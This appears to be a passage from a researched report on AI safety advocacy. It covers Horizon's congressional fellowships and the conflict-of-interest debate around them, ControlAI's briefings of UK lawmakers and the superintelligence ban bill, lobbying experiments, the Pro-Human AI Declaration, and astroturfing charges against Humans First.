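Zwetsloot had the idea for Horizon while hiring for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He kept meeting people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy, which made hiring them feel risky. He had no charity of his own, so Open Philanthropy incubated the fellowship and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent $2.66 million in its first independent year. Its other donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

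In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation. Each of the three had a Horizon fellow, although Young's office said its fellow worked mostly on biotechnology. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require developers of advanced AI to obtain licences, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee had also taken fellows.

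The fellows' work was harder to establish. Photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate meeting with technology executives and researchers. Open Philanthropy stated on a web page that fellows would help draft legislation. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Heinrich's spokesperson said that senior staff always supervised the fellow in his office. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked largely on a law about semiconductors and research, and was later hired by the committee full-time.

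### The conflict-of-interest charge

Tim Stretton of POGO told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the connection to Open Philanthropy. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a supposedly independent foundation to supply foreign policy experts to congressional offices.

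Stretton's charge combines a financial conflict with a political one. The financial part rests on Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and Dustin Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that licensing would entrench those two companies. But Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to require licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". A fellow who promoted licensing would therefore have been supporting a policy that OpenAI had asked for and Anthropic's co-founder had publicly opposed.

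The political conflict is more serious. Open Philanthropy wanted the government to take catastrophic risk seriously, and it helped pay for people who advised legislators on it. Congress's rules don't deal with this very well. The Senate Ethics Manual bars fellows from issues "related to the interest of the individual company or industry providing such funding", as quoted in POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, but a philanthropic foundation is neither a company nor an industry. If Congress extended the rule to any subject a funder cares about, a health charity could no longer sponsor a fellow who works on health, and many long-standing programmes would have to close or change.

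POGO responds, in part, that fellowships exist to educate the fellow and should not supply offices with free labour. When it ran its own programme in 2018 and 2019, it published each fellow's stipend and host office, barred fellows from work that would benefit POGO, and limited its conversations with them to employment matters. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Stretton recommended this approach to every sponsor and asked for a one-year ban on former fellows lobbying the office where they had served.

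Zwetsloot replied to Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. Horizon also refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the funder had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even in the first year, and he rejected the suggestion of a financial motive.

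There is some evidence against the claim about screening. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. Some fellows have also published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing heavy regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. But the Open Philanthropy document also said that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". If the programme mostly attracted people who already agreed with it, a funder wouldn't need to give them instructions.

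Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from its original funder. The Washington Examiner later reported that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first independent year. Horizon could depend on its main donor's money to keep its programme running even if that donor gives it no instructions.

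### TechCongress and AAAS

Both Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out that other groups do the same. TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists on Capitol Hill, pays its fellows in full. Its policy is not to send fellows to the same office two years in a row, because they should not replace permanent staff (TechCongress' *How to host a fellow*). Its fellows also work on contested AI questions. One in the January 2025 group went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to work on export controls, as a Horizon fellow had earlier.

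AAAS works more like a broker, helping fellows from more than 30 partner organisations find offices without choosing or paying them. Some partners have clear interests in legislation. The American Nuclear Society paid one fellow $60,000 while he worked for the Senate energy committee on a bill that would have allowed experimental reactors at government sites. The society endorsed the bill, and the committee later hired the fellow. AAAS fellows have sometimes named AAAS on their Senate forms when another group was paying them, so the forms can hide industry sponsors as well as philanthropic ones.

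Horizon is therefore not unusual in paying people to work on subjects that interest its donors, but it differs in how much of its early money came from a single funder with strong views on one of the main subjects its fellows cover.

### Do fellows change what legislators do?

The Washington Examiner's best case for influence involves Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports to China. Banks' office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the act.

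National security hawks also want limits on chip exports. A senator who already worries about China has good reason to pick a fellow who knows about chips, so in this case the senator's views might explain both the fellow's presence and the bill.

The same difficulty arises with industry fellows. In 2015 the Energy Department's laboratories wanted an exemption from a law that tightened oversight of federal IT spending. Senator Lamar Alexander of Tennessee led the effort, and the exemption went into a spending bill. At the time, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory was paying a fellow in his office $168,000 a year. POGO saw the appearance of a conflict of interest in this arrangement. But Oak Ridge is in Tennessee, so Alexander might well have sought the exemption without the fellow.

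Lawmakers' concern about catastrophic risk seems to have fallen at first after 2023, when it should have grown if a dozen fellows could steer Congress. In 2024 Politico reported that a loose campaign was persuading lawmakers that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. IBM and Meta led the campaign, and its participants included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, wanted to know a year later exactly what threat a law would be meant to stop. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Representative Jay Obernolte said his colleagues no longer expected "an army of evil robots" and called licensing "the wrong path".

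Both men have since changed position again. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in 2026, and Lieu wants developers to keep a working off switch. Neither had dropped all concern in 2024, though, and Obernolte's bill requires audits and disclosure, not the licences he had rejected. These changes make it implausible that the fellowships controlled the debate, but they don't rule out smaller effects. A fellow can decide which experts a senator meets, or spot a badly drafted clause, without changing anyone's views on extinction risk.

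Horizon's records could support a better test. Most fellows receive several offers, so there should be offices that made an offer to a fellow who chose another office. Researchers could compare the bills, letters and hearings of those offices with those of the offices the fellows joined. This would remove much of the bias that arises because offices already interested in AI are the ones that ask for AI fellows. Some bias would remain, because fellows may choose the office where they expect to achieve most.

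A fellowship may also influence policy later, through the fellow's career. TechCongress had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, and 35 of them had become congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). One became a policy adviser to Senator Cynthia Lummis, covering AI and export controls. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, a broader category than congressional staff. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation for donors, also stresses how many alumni stay in public service.

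Horizon has kept growing despite the criticism. By late 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and by mid-2026 its network had more than 100 fellows and alumni. It has also started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as quickly as possible. Once a former fellow takes a permanent government job, the public pays their salary and the Senate's reports on outside pay stop, even if they still work on the same issues.

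## Briefing lawmakers one by one

A fellow helps a single office for a year or two, but campaigners who want to reach hundreds of legislators can ask each of them for a meeting. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has done this in the UK since late 2024. Its campaign is unusually well documented, though mostly by ControlAI or people who work with it. MPs don't have to disclose their meetings with campaigners, so outsiders can't check how many briefings took place.

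### From first contact to signature

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), writes that it approached all UK lawmakers cold. About three employees briefed those who agreed to meet, explaining why superintelligence might cause human extinction and asking them to support a public statement. ControlAI also works with video creators and offers the public a tool for writing to lawmakers.

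García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings held between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126 of them, and the other 14 were for staff only. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

The first staffers and MPs to see the statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word but changed other things in response to lawmakers' feedback. One parliamentarian stopped a briefing halfway through to ask what they could do about the problem, and García Martínez now brings up practical next steps earlier.

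On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the EA movement, lgonza and a co-author published an analysis of the campaign's results up to 5 May 2026. With the later steps added, the campaign looks like this:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Meetings by May 2026 | More than 160 |
| Lawmakers who signed the statement | 125 (93 at Westminster, 32 in the devolved legislatures) |
| Public statements on extinction risk that followed briefings | 20 |
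| House of Lords debates | 2 |
| Amendments to a government bill | 1, with 11 MPs as co-sponsors |
| MPs and peers who asked the prime minister to back a ban, September 2026 | More than 70 |
| Bills introduced | 1 |

ControlAI says that 48.5% of the lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign. That figure leaves out anyone who already supported it or who signed without a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than 40 of the 125 probably came some other way. Emails from the public explain only a few of these. ControlAI's UK subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated five to ten signatures.

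Many of the others probably came through colleagues. García Martínez recalls that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50. After that, existing supporters began introducing ControlAI to other members, and each new signature took less work.

The conversion rate is much lower if one counts from the first approach. lgonza and the co-author put the signatories at 8.9% of all parliamentarians, which implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the Commons and Lords without the devolved legislatures. Excluding the 32 signatories from those legislatures lowers the share to about 6.6%. ControlAI persuades about half of those who agree to hear its case, and they may well have been more open to it than those who never replied.

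The Lords debates took place in January 2026. The peer who opened the first urged the government to recognise an extinction threat, prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and seek an international prohibition. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the second by asking about plans for an international moratorium, and thanked ControlAI for its support, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary records. Another group, PauseAI, campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. An MP who opened a Commons debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for help in preparing it (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

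In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, working with ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that it could be the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. The House had not considered the amendment when lgonza and a co-author wrote about it in May.

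### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and made some of the best use of its staff. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They disclose all of this and invite criticism. The table below uses their figures for four of the eight campaigns. The second row and some of the yearly rates are calculated from those figures.

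| Campaign | Supporters counted | Period | Per year | Staff working on legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 months | 70 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
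| Results UK (international development) | More than 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 |

ControlAI's rate depends a good deal on which signatories are counted. The other campaigns in the table that sought signatures counted only members at Westminster, and two of them counted only MPs. About half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories are MPs, or around 35 MPs a year, well below the People's Pledge's rate. The rate also depends on the starting date. The analysis begins in December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, and counting from then would lower the headline rate from 94 a year to about 75.

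It is also unclear whether ControlAI's staff were more efficient than Zero Hour's. ControlAI signed up about 31 lawmakers a year for each employee recruiting them, or 23 counting only those at Westminster. Zero Hour signed up between 22 and 45 a year per employee, depending on whether it had one or two people in that role, though it also had a team of volunteers.

Comparing a new campaign with the lifetime average of an old one is unfair to the old one. Results UK has spent much of its 40 years maintaining relationships, and its supporters are members of parliamentary groups it helps to run. But lgonza and the co-author chose well-known, fairly successful campaigns, which makes it harder for ControlAI to outperform them. They are also right that most of those campaigns started with a more familiar issue, better connections or famous supporters.

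Their rating of ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment is more doubtful. Labour's 2024 manifesto had already promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models (LabourList, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025), and the statement asked the government to keep that promise. Labour MPs who signed it were endorsing their own party's programme, although the statement's language about extinction may still have made some of them nervous.

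The campaigns differ most in what they achieved. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the EU referendum. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that signatures are not policy and that they can't tell how many signatories would have reached similar views without a briefing.

ControlAI mostly meets backbenchers, while the industry mostly meets ministers. Between late 2024 and late 2025, lgonza and their co-author found at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI that involved the industry, and about one that involved ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, Google and its AI lab DeepMind had 37 meetings, against 28 for everyone outside the industry combined. A minister may have good reasons to meet companies that often, and the count doesn't cover what they discussed. But the government controls most of Parliament's time, so a group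 with access mainly to backbenchers will find it hard to turn support into law.

### What lawmakers signed and what ControlAI wanted next

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which is three short paragraphs long, begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then says that specialised AI brings benefits but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by saying that the UK can have the benefits and limit the risks by keeping its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

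The statement doesn't mention a ban. Someone could consistently sign it while wanting only audits and incident reports, and a British version of the FRONTIER Act would meet the request.

ControlAI later asked for much more. García Martínez writes that as parliamentarians came to understand the issue, the conversations moved on to a prohibition. ControlAI then drafted one, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and Sobel introduced it in the Commons on 8 September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage UK security because it can overcome, evade or undermine the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police.

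Under ControlAI's draft, anyone who developed such a system deliberately or recklessly could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The draft also covers work on systems that fall well short of superintelligence. It would outlaw efforts to have AI systems carry out AI research with real autonomy. Attempts to make a model materially better at hacking on its own, or at manipulating people into serious harm, would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Ministers would have to monitor large suppliers of computing power and work towards an international ban.

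Some signatories clearly support that step. In a July 2026 article for PoliticsHome, Sobel argued for a global ban while describing the coalition's request as binding regulation. Others have different priorities. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer and leading supporter of the campaign, told Ahmed (2026) that success would mean serious investment in British AI, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and guardrails (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). She didn't ask for a ban, though guardrails might include one.

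A signature on the statement is therefore good evidence that a lawmaker was willing to be publicly associated with a warning about extinction. García Martínez similarly describes it as a signal that others can verify. A signature is weak evidence that the lawmaker would vote for Sobel's bill, and it doesn't show that the briefing changed their mind. On a web page that also calls for a ban, ControlAI describes the signatories as supporters of its campaign to prevent extinction from AI, which makes these limits easy to miss.

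The letter that ControlAI published three days after Sobel introduced the bill is better evidence of support for a prohibition. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). They asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use the UK's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. Several signatories, including Butler and the Labour MP John McDonnell, had also signed the earlier statement. The overlap suggests that a good number of ControlAI's earlier supporters also back a prohibition, though 70 is a small part of Parliament.

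### The government's answer

The government has taken the risk seriously for some time without accepting the remedy. A minister said in a written answer in November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" but that existing rules already regulated AI. In its reply to the first Lords debate, the government pointed to its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and to a fund of up to £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control.

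The UK government rejected Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it, saying a ban was not the "right approach". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security. Its opposition makes the bill very unlikely to become law. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that such bills rarely pass because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Their sponsors often want publicity more than a new law, and Sobel's bill has done fairly well by that standard. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, when MPs first debate its principles, for 13 November.

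Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because the UK had already in effect banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that a developer that trains on unlicensed material may be sued by the copyright owners but is unlikely to have committed a crime. A company that paid for its data, or trained its model abroad, would not face this copyright problem.

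Burnham has moved closer to the campaigners' view of the danger. He told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction, and that humans must always keep control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails he wants other countries to agree to, including openness about risks and independent checks on developers. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek an international "Manchester Compact" during the G20 presidency.

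Two of these points, treating AI as a security threat and using the G20 to act on it, resemble what the letter's signatories had asked for, though nothing Burnham proposed amounts to a ban. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office. But Burnham attributed his concern to the AI Security Institute and to conversations with the heads of AI companies, and he had other reasons to worry. The week before, a cyberattack had disrupted a large government department, and he said AI tools had enabled it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). ControlAI may have made it easier for him to speak this way by showing that politicians from several parties would support him.

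### Who pays for it, and where it is going

ControlAI's supporters are much easier to identify than its funders. Neither Miotti's summary of results nor the account by lgonza and a co-author identifies who paid for the briefings. Miotti invites donors to get in touch, but says only that the team had fewer than 15 people and a small budget compared with the scale of the problem. lgonza and the co-author call funding ControlAI one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, but their evidence is the number of signatures per employee, and they don't say how much the campaign cost.

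ControlAI is now using the same approach elsewhere. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months. Parliament then held hearings on AI risk, and the witnesses included Miotti and people from the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the United States, the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 offices over a similar period. ControlAI also has one employee in Germany and plans to work in all the G7 countries.

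It also says it is helping legislators abroad to introduce bans like Sobel's. Senator Sanders introduced his in the US on 3 September, five days before Sobel. The American bill's threshold is human-level ability, while the British bill's depends on whether a system could defeat the state's ability to protect itself. A very capable model might therefore count as superintelligence under the American bill but not the British one.

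### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress directly about catastrophic risk and had to close in 2025. In two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. It also drafted more modest bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and safety planning.

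The center had some small successes. Congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, one of which gave a safety office broader powers. Three offices quoted its endorsements in their press releases. Even so, a former employee who wrote about the closure admits not knowing how much difference the center made.

The immediate cause of the closure was a lack of money. The former employee partly blames the center for hiring too quickly, putting people in unsuitable jobs and never settling on one strategy, and adds that two members of the founding team left early. But funders also held advocacy to a very high standard because they feared that a clumsy campaign could make AI safety a partisan issue or lead to a bad law that would be hard to repeal. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund was an exception and supported the center more than once. The former employee, who wants funders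 to give more to direct advocacy, roughly estimates that it receives less than 3% of AI safety funding. The estimate is based mainly on published grants.

ControlAI's method may suit funders better. The center spent most of its time with staff and asked for a complicated law, so much of its work left no public trace. ControlAI usually speaks to the lawmaker in person and asks for a signature, which produces a list of names that anyone can count. It also had easier access to lawmakers, because British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff, while members of Congress have far larger offices to deal with visitors. The two records don't show which group changed more minds, although the number of signatures makes ControlAI look more successful.

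### What experiments have found

To find out whether lobbying changes minds, researchers need to know what legislators would have done without it. Some have worked this out by choosing at random which legislators to lobby and comparing them with the rest.

Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) tested email lobbying in New Hampshire. Supporters of a bill on smoke-free workplaces emailed a random selection of state legislators, and Bergan found that the emails had a substantial effect on the legislators' votes. In a later experiment in Michigan, Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to phone legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for it.

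Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer ran four field experiments in two state legislatures and found no detectable effect of lobbying (*The Limits of Lobbying*).

These findings can be reconciled because legislatures are small, which makes the estimates from each experiment imprecise. If researchers lobbied half of a group of 150 evenly divided legislators, the difference between the two halves would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, before any adjustment for party. An experiment of that size could easily miss a real effect of 12 points. For the same reason, the true effect in Michigan could be much smaller or larger than 12 points. The null results make it unlikely that a meeting routinely transforms a legislator's position, but smaller effects remain possible.

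None of the experiments closely resembles what ControlAI does. The legislators in Bergan's experiment heard from the public about a bill they would soon vote on. ControlAI's staff introduce lawmakers to an unfamiliar subject and ask for a signature, which carries much less risk for them than a vote. People are probably easier to persuade when they have no settled opinion and little to lose. If so, briefings could be quite effective at collecting signatures and still have little effect on votes.

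ControlAI could test this as it expands. One employee can't meet every lawmaker in a country at once, so some have to wait. If ControlAI drew the order at random, it could compare lawmakers briefed first with those still waiting on their parliamentary questions and votes, as well as signatures. The main difficulty would be that lawmakers talk to each other. If those briefed first persuaded colleagues who were still waiting, as García Martínez says happened in Westminster, the comparison would make the briefings look less effective than they were.

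## Building coalitions and public campaigns

Even a lawmaker persuaded by a briefing will want to know how many voters care, and AI safety advocates have not had a good answer. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranks human extinction last among its worries about AI, behind job losses and the effect on relationships. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story in the Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that the movement's donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on elite institutions over the previous decade.

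Unions, churches and parents' groups already have members whom legislators listen to. Safety groups can offer them technical knowledge, and often the money and staff to run a joint campaign. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, described the benefit to her union in an interview for Nguyen (2026), *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. She said the union could by itself press for child safety, but lawmakers get nervous when several unions, religious groups and people from the other party join in.

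Conservative allies became especially valuable after Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2024. Many conservatives were already uneasy about AI. In a 2025 Pew poll, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that the proposed moratorium on state AI laws would have undone a child-protection law her state had just passed (*How MAGA learned to love AI safety*). Safety groups are also spending to widen this support. In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project aimed at Republicans and other conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

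### The New Orleans meeting

In early January 2026, about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans at the invitation of Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. They didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. The group included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, Trump-supporting commentators and people from the Progressive Democrats of America. The list of attendees remains private.

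The institute deliberately left out the AI companies. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar had produced 23 principles for AI research, endorsed by Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who now run competing AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that when companies attend a meeting, their views tend to take over because of their size and funding.

The group agreed on a text quickly, and 94% of attendees approved even its least popular position. But the institute had chosen the attendees, and some of the positions are hard to oppose, such as the call for developers to prioritise "solving real problems and creating authentic value".

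The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March with 33 principles under five headings. The seven under "Keeping Humans in Charge" contain most of what the safety camp wants, including off switches, independent oversight and the conditional ban on superintelligence that the institute had called for in 2025. The other 26 deal mainly with children, family life, monopolies, privacy and legal liability. Under some of these, chatbots would have to be tested before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking, and executives responsible for catastrophic harm could face criminal penalties.

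The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour group, supported the spirit of the declaration but attached a statement of what it thought was missing. It wanted stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in how employers adopt AI. It also warned against conceding that adoption is inevitable. The 33 principles also omit discrimination in housing and hiring, the main concern of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. They don't cover preemption, chip exports or data centres, which are some of the most disputed questions in AI policy. Taking a side on them would probably have lost the declaration signatures.

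The signatories now include 908 individuals and 313 organisations. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and Steve Bannon all endorsed it. The institute first told reporters that the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, had signed, but later corrected this, saying the signatory was the Tech Institute, a separate entity.

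To test the declaration's appeal, the institute polled 1,004 likely voters. Given two options, 80% chose keeping humans in charge "with strong oversight and limits" and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. The wording makes the first option easy to choose, so a more informative result is that 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe. This is consistent with the Seismic Foundation's research, because people can support a ban when a pollster suggests it and still care much more about their jobs.

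The institute is also advertising to make voters care more about AI. Its press release *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) describes a campaign costing up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which all had Senate races in November. As a charity, the institute could not support a candidate, but it could encourage voters to ask candidates about AI. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, has since co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition with Frank McCourt of Project Liberty and others. The coalition has more than 50 member organisations, and its work includes coordinating policy and developing campaign messages.

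### How Humans First began

Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme *War Room*, told the New Orleans gathering that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement". At the time, he was already helping to set up an organisation that critics later accused of engineering such a movement.

Allen objects to AI mainly because he sees it as part of an attempt to transcend human nature. He was never convinced that it would cause collective ruin, but he thought the warnings, even if exaggerated, could be the basis of a social movement. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, he began discussing the idea in summer 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First. The center also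 lent the group start-up money, which it was to repay from donations, as NBC News first reported.

Humans First launched in March as a nonpartisan group. Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led its left wing, and Amy Kremer led its right. Kremer was an early Tea Party leader who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. People at the center had asked others in AI safety who could lead conservatives, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI had recommended her.

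The balance was hard to see at a church meeting in New York that month. Spitfire News reported that the audience seemed to lean liberal and that all three organisers who spoke had left-wing backgrounds, while Allen sat silently in a back corner. The organisers promoted a pledge asking politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

In April Humans First became a conservative group with Kremer as chair, and announced that its progressive staff would form a separate organisation. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right work differently and use different language. In Transformer's view, criticism from conservatives who favour light-touch regulation, some of whom have influence with Trump, also contributed a good deal to the change. Allen left because he wanted the group to stay nonpartisan, and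 McCoy has also left.

A month later more than 60 Trump supporters signed a Humans First letter asking the president to require safety testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Bannon and dozens of pastors and regional activists among the signatories, along with Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute.

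The group then turned to data centres. On 18 July it coordinated 142 protests in 42 states, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). More than 30 people protested against a local project in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Renee Spaziani, who helped organise that protest, had seen a Facebook advertisement for the day of protests, though Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for one. She learned of Kremer's part in the January 6 rally from a journalist that day. None of the protesters who spoke to Transformer seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. Spitfire News, reporting from the same protest, found that some people didn't know about the group's link to Trump's movement.

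Kremer was meeting lawmakers in Washington a few days later, which shows she had access to Congress. There is less evidence of access to the president. Sources familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). Those anonymous sources may have wanted to belittle a critic of Trump's policy, but no public evidence contradicts them.

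### The astroturfing charge

In March, Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the newsletter The Dossier, accused Humans First of astroturfing. He argued in *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that effective altruists needed a group that didn't look like theirs to reach conservatives. He pointed out that Humans First's website didn't mention the center's employees who had founded the group, and that staff of EA-aligned organisations had once filled its Instagram account. After the April change, he wrote in The Dossier that members of a real movement would have revolted at such a sudden switch.

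Other critics stressed the group's links to the left. In *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion*, a Fox News report, Schmad (2026) found that Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists had helped with the July protests. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) repeated the findings and called the group's conservative label "a lie". But Humans First had openly invited local groups to sign up for the protests, and opposition to data centres is common in both parties, so left-wing organisers would be likely to take part whoever controls Humans First.

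Some of the critics have undisclosed or rival funders of their own. Transformer identifies Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) with undisclosed donors that promotes Trump's AI agenda. Neither of his articles mentions the group, though he may have joined it after writing them. Townhall's article embeds two of the group's social media posts, one of which mocks the turnout at the protests. Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille, helps run the advocacy arm of Leading the Future. These ties are a reason to check the critics' claims, but the central claims hold up. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, also reports the incorporation and the loan.

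Astroturfing means presenting a campaign run or paid for by an organisation as a spontaneous movement of citizens. To judge whether a group is astroturfing, one can ask who started it, who pays for it, who makes its decisions, whether its supporters are real, and whether they know who is behind it.

Schachtel is right about who started Humans First. Two employees of an AI safety nonprofit incorporated it, and some of their colleagues helped look for someone to lead its conservative wing. Although Allen contributed to the idea, the group did not arise spontaneously.

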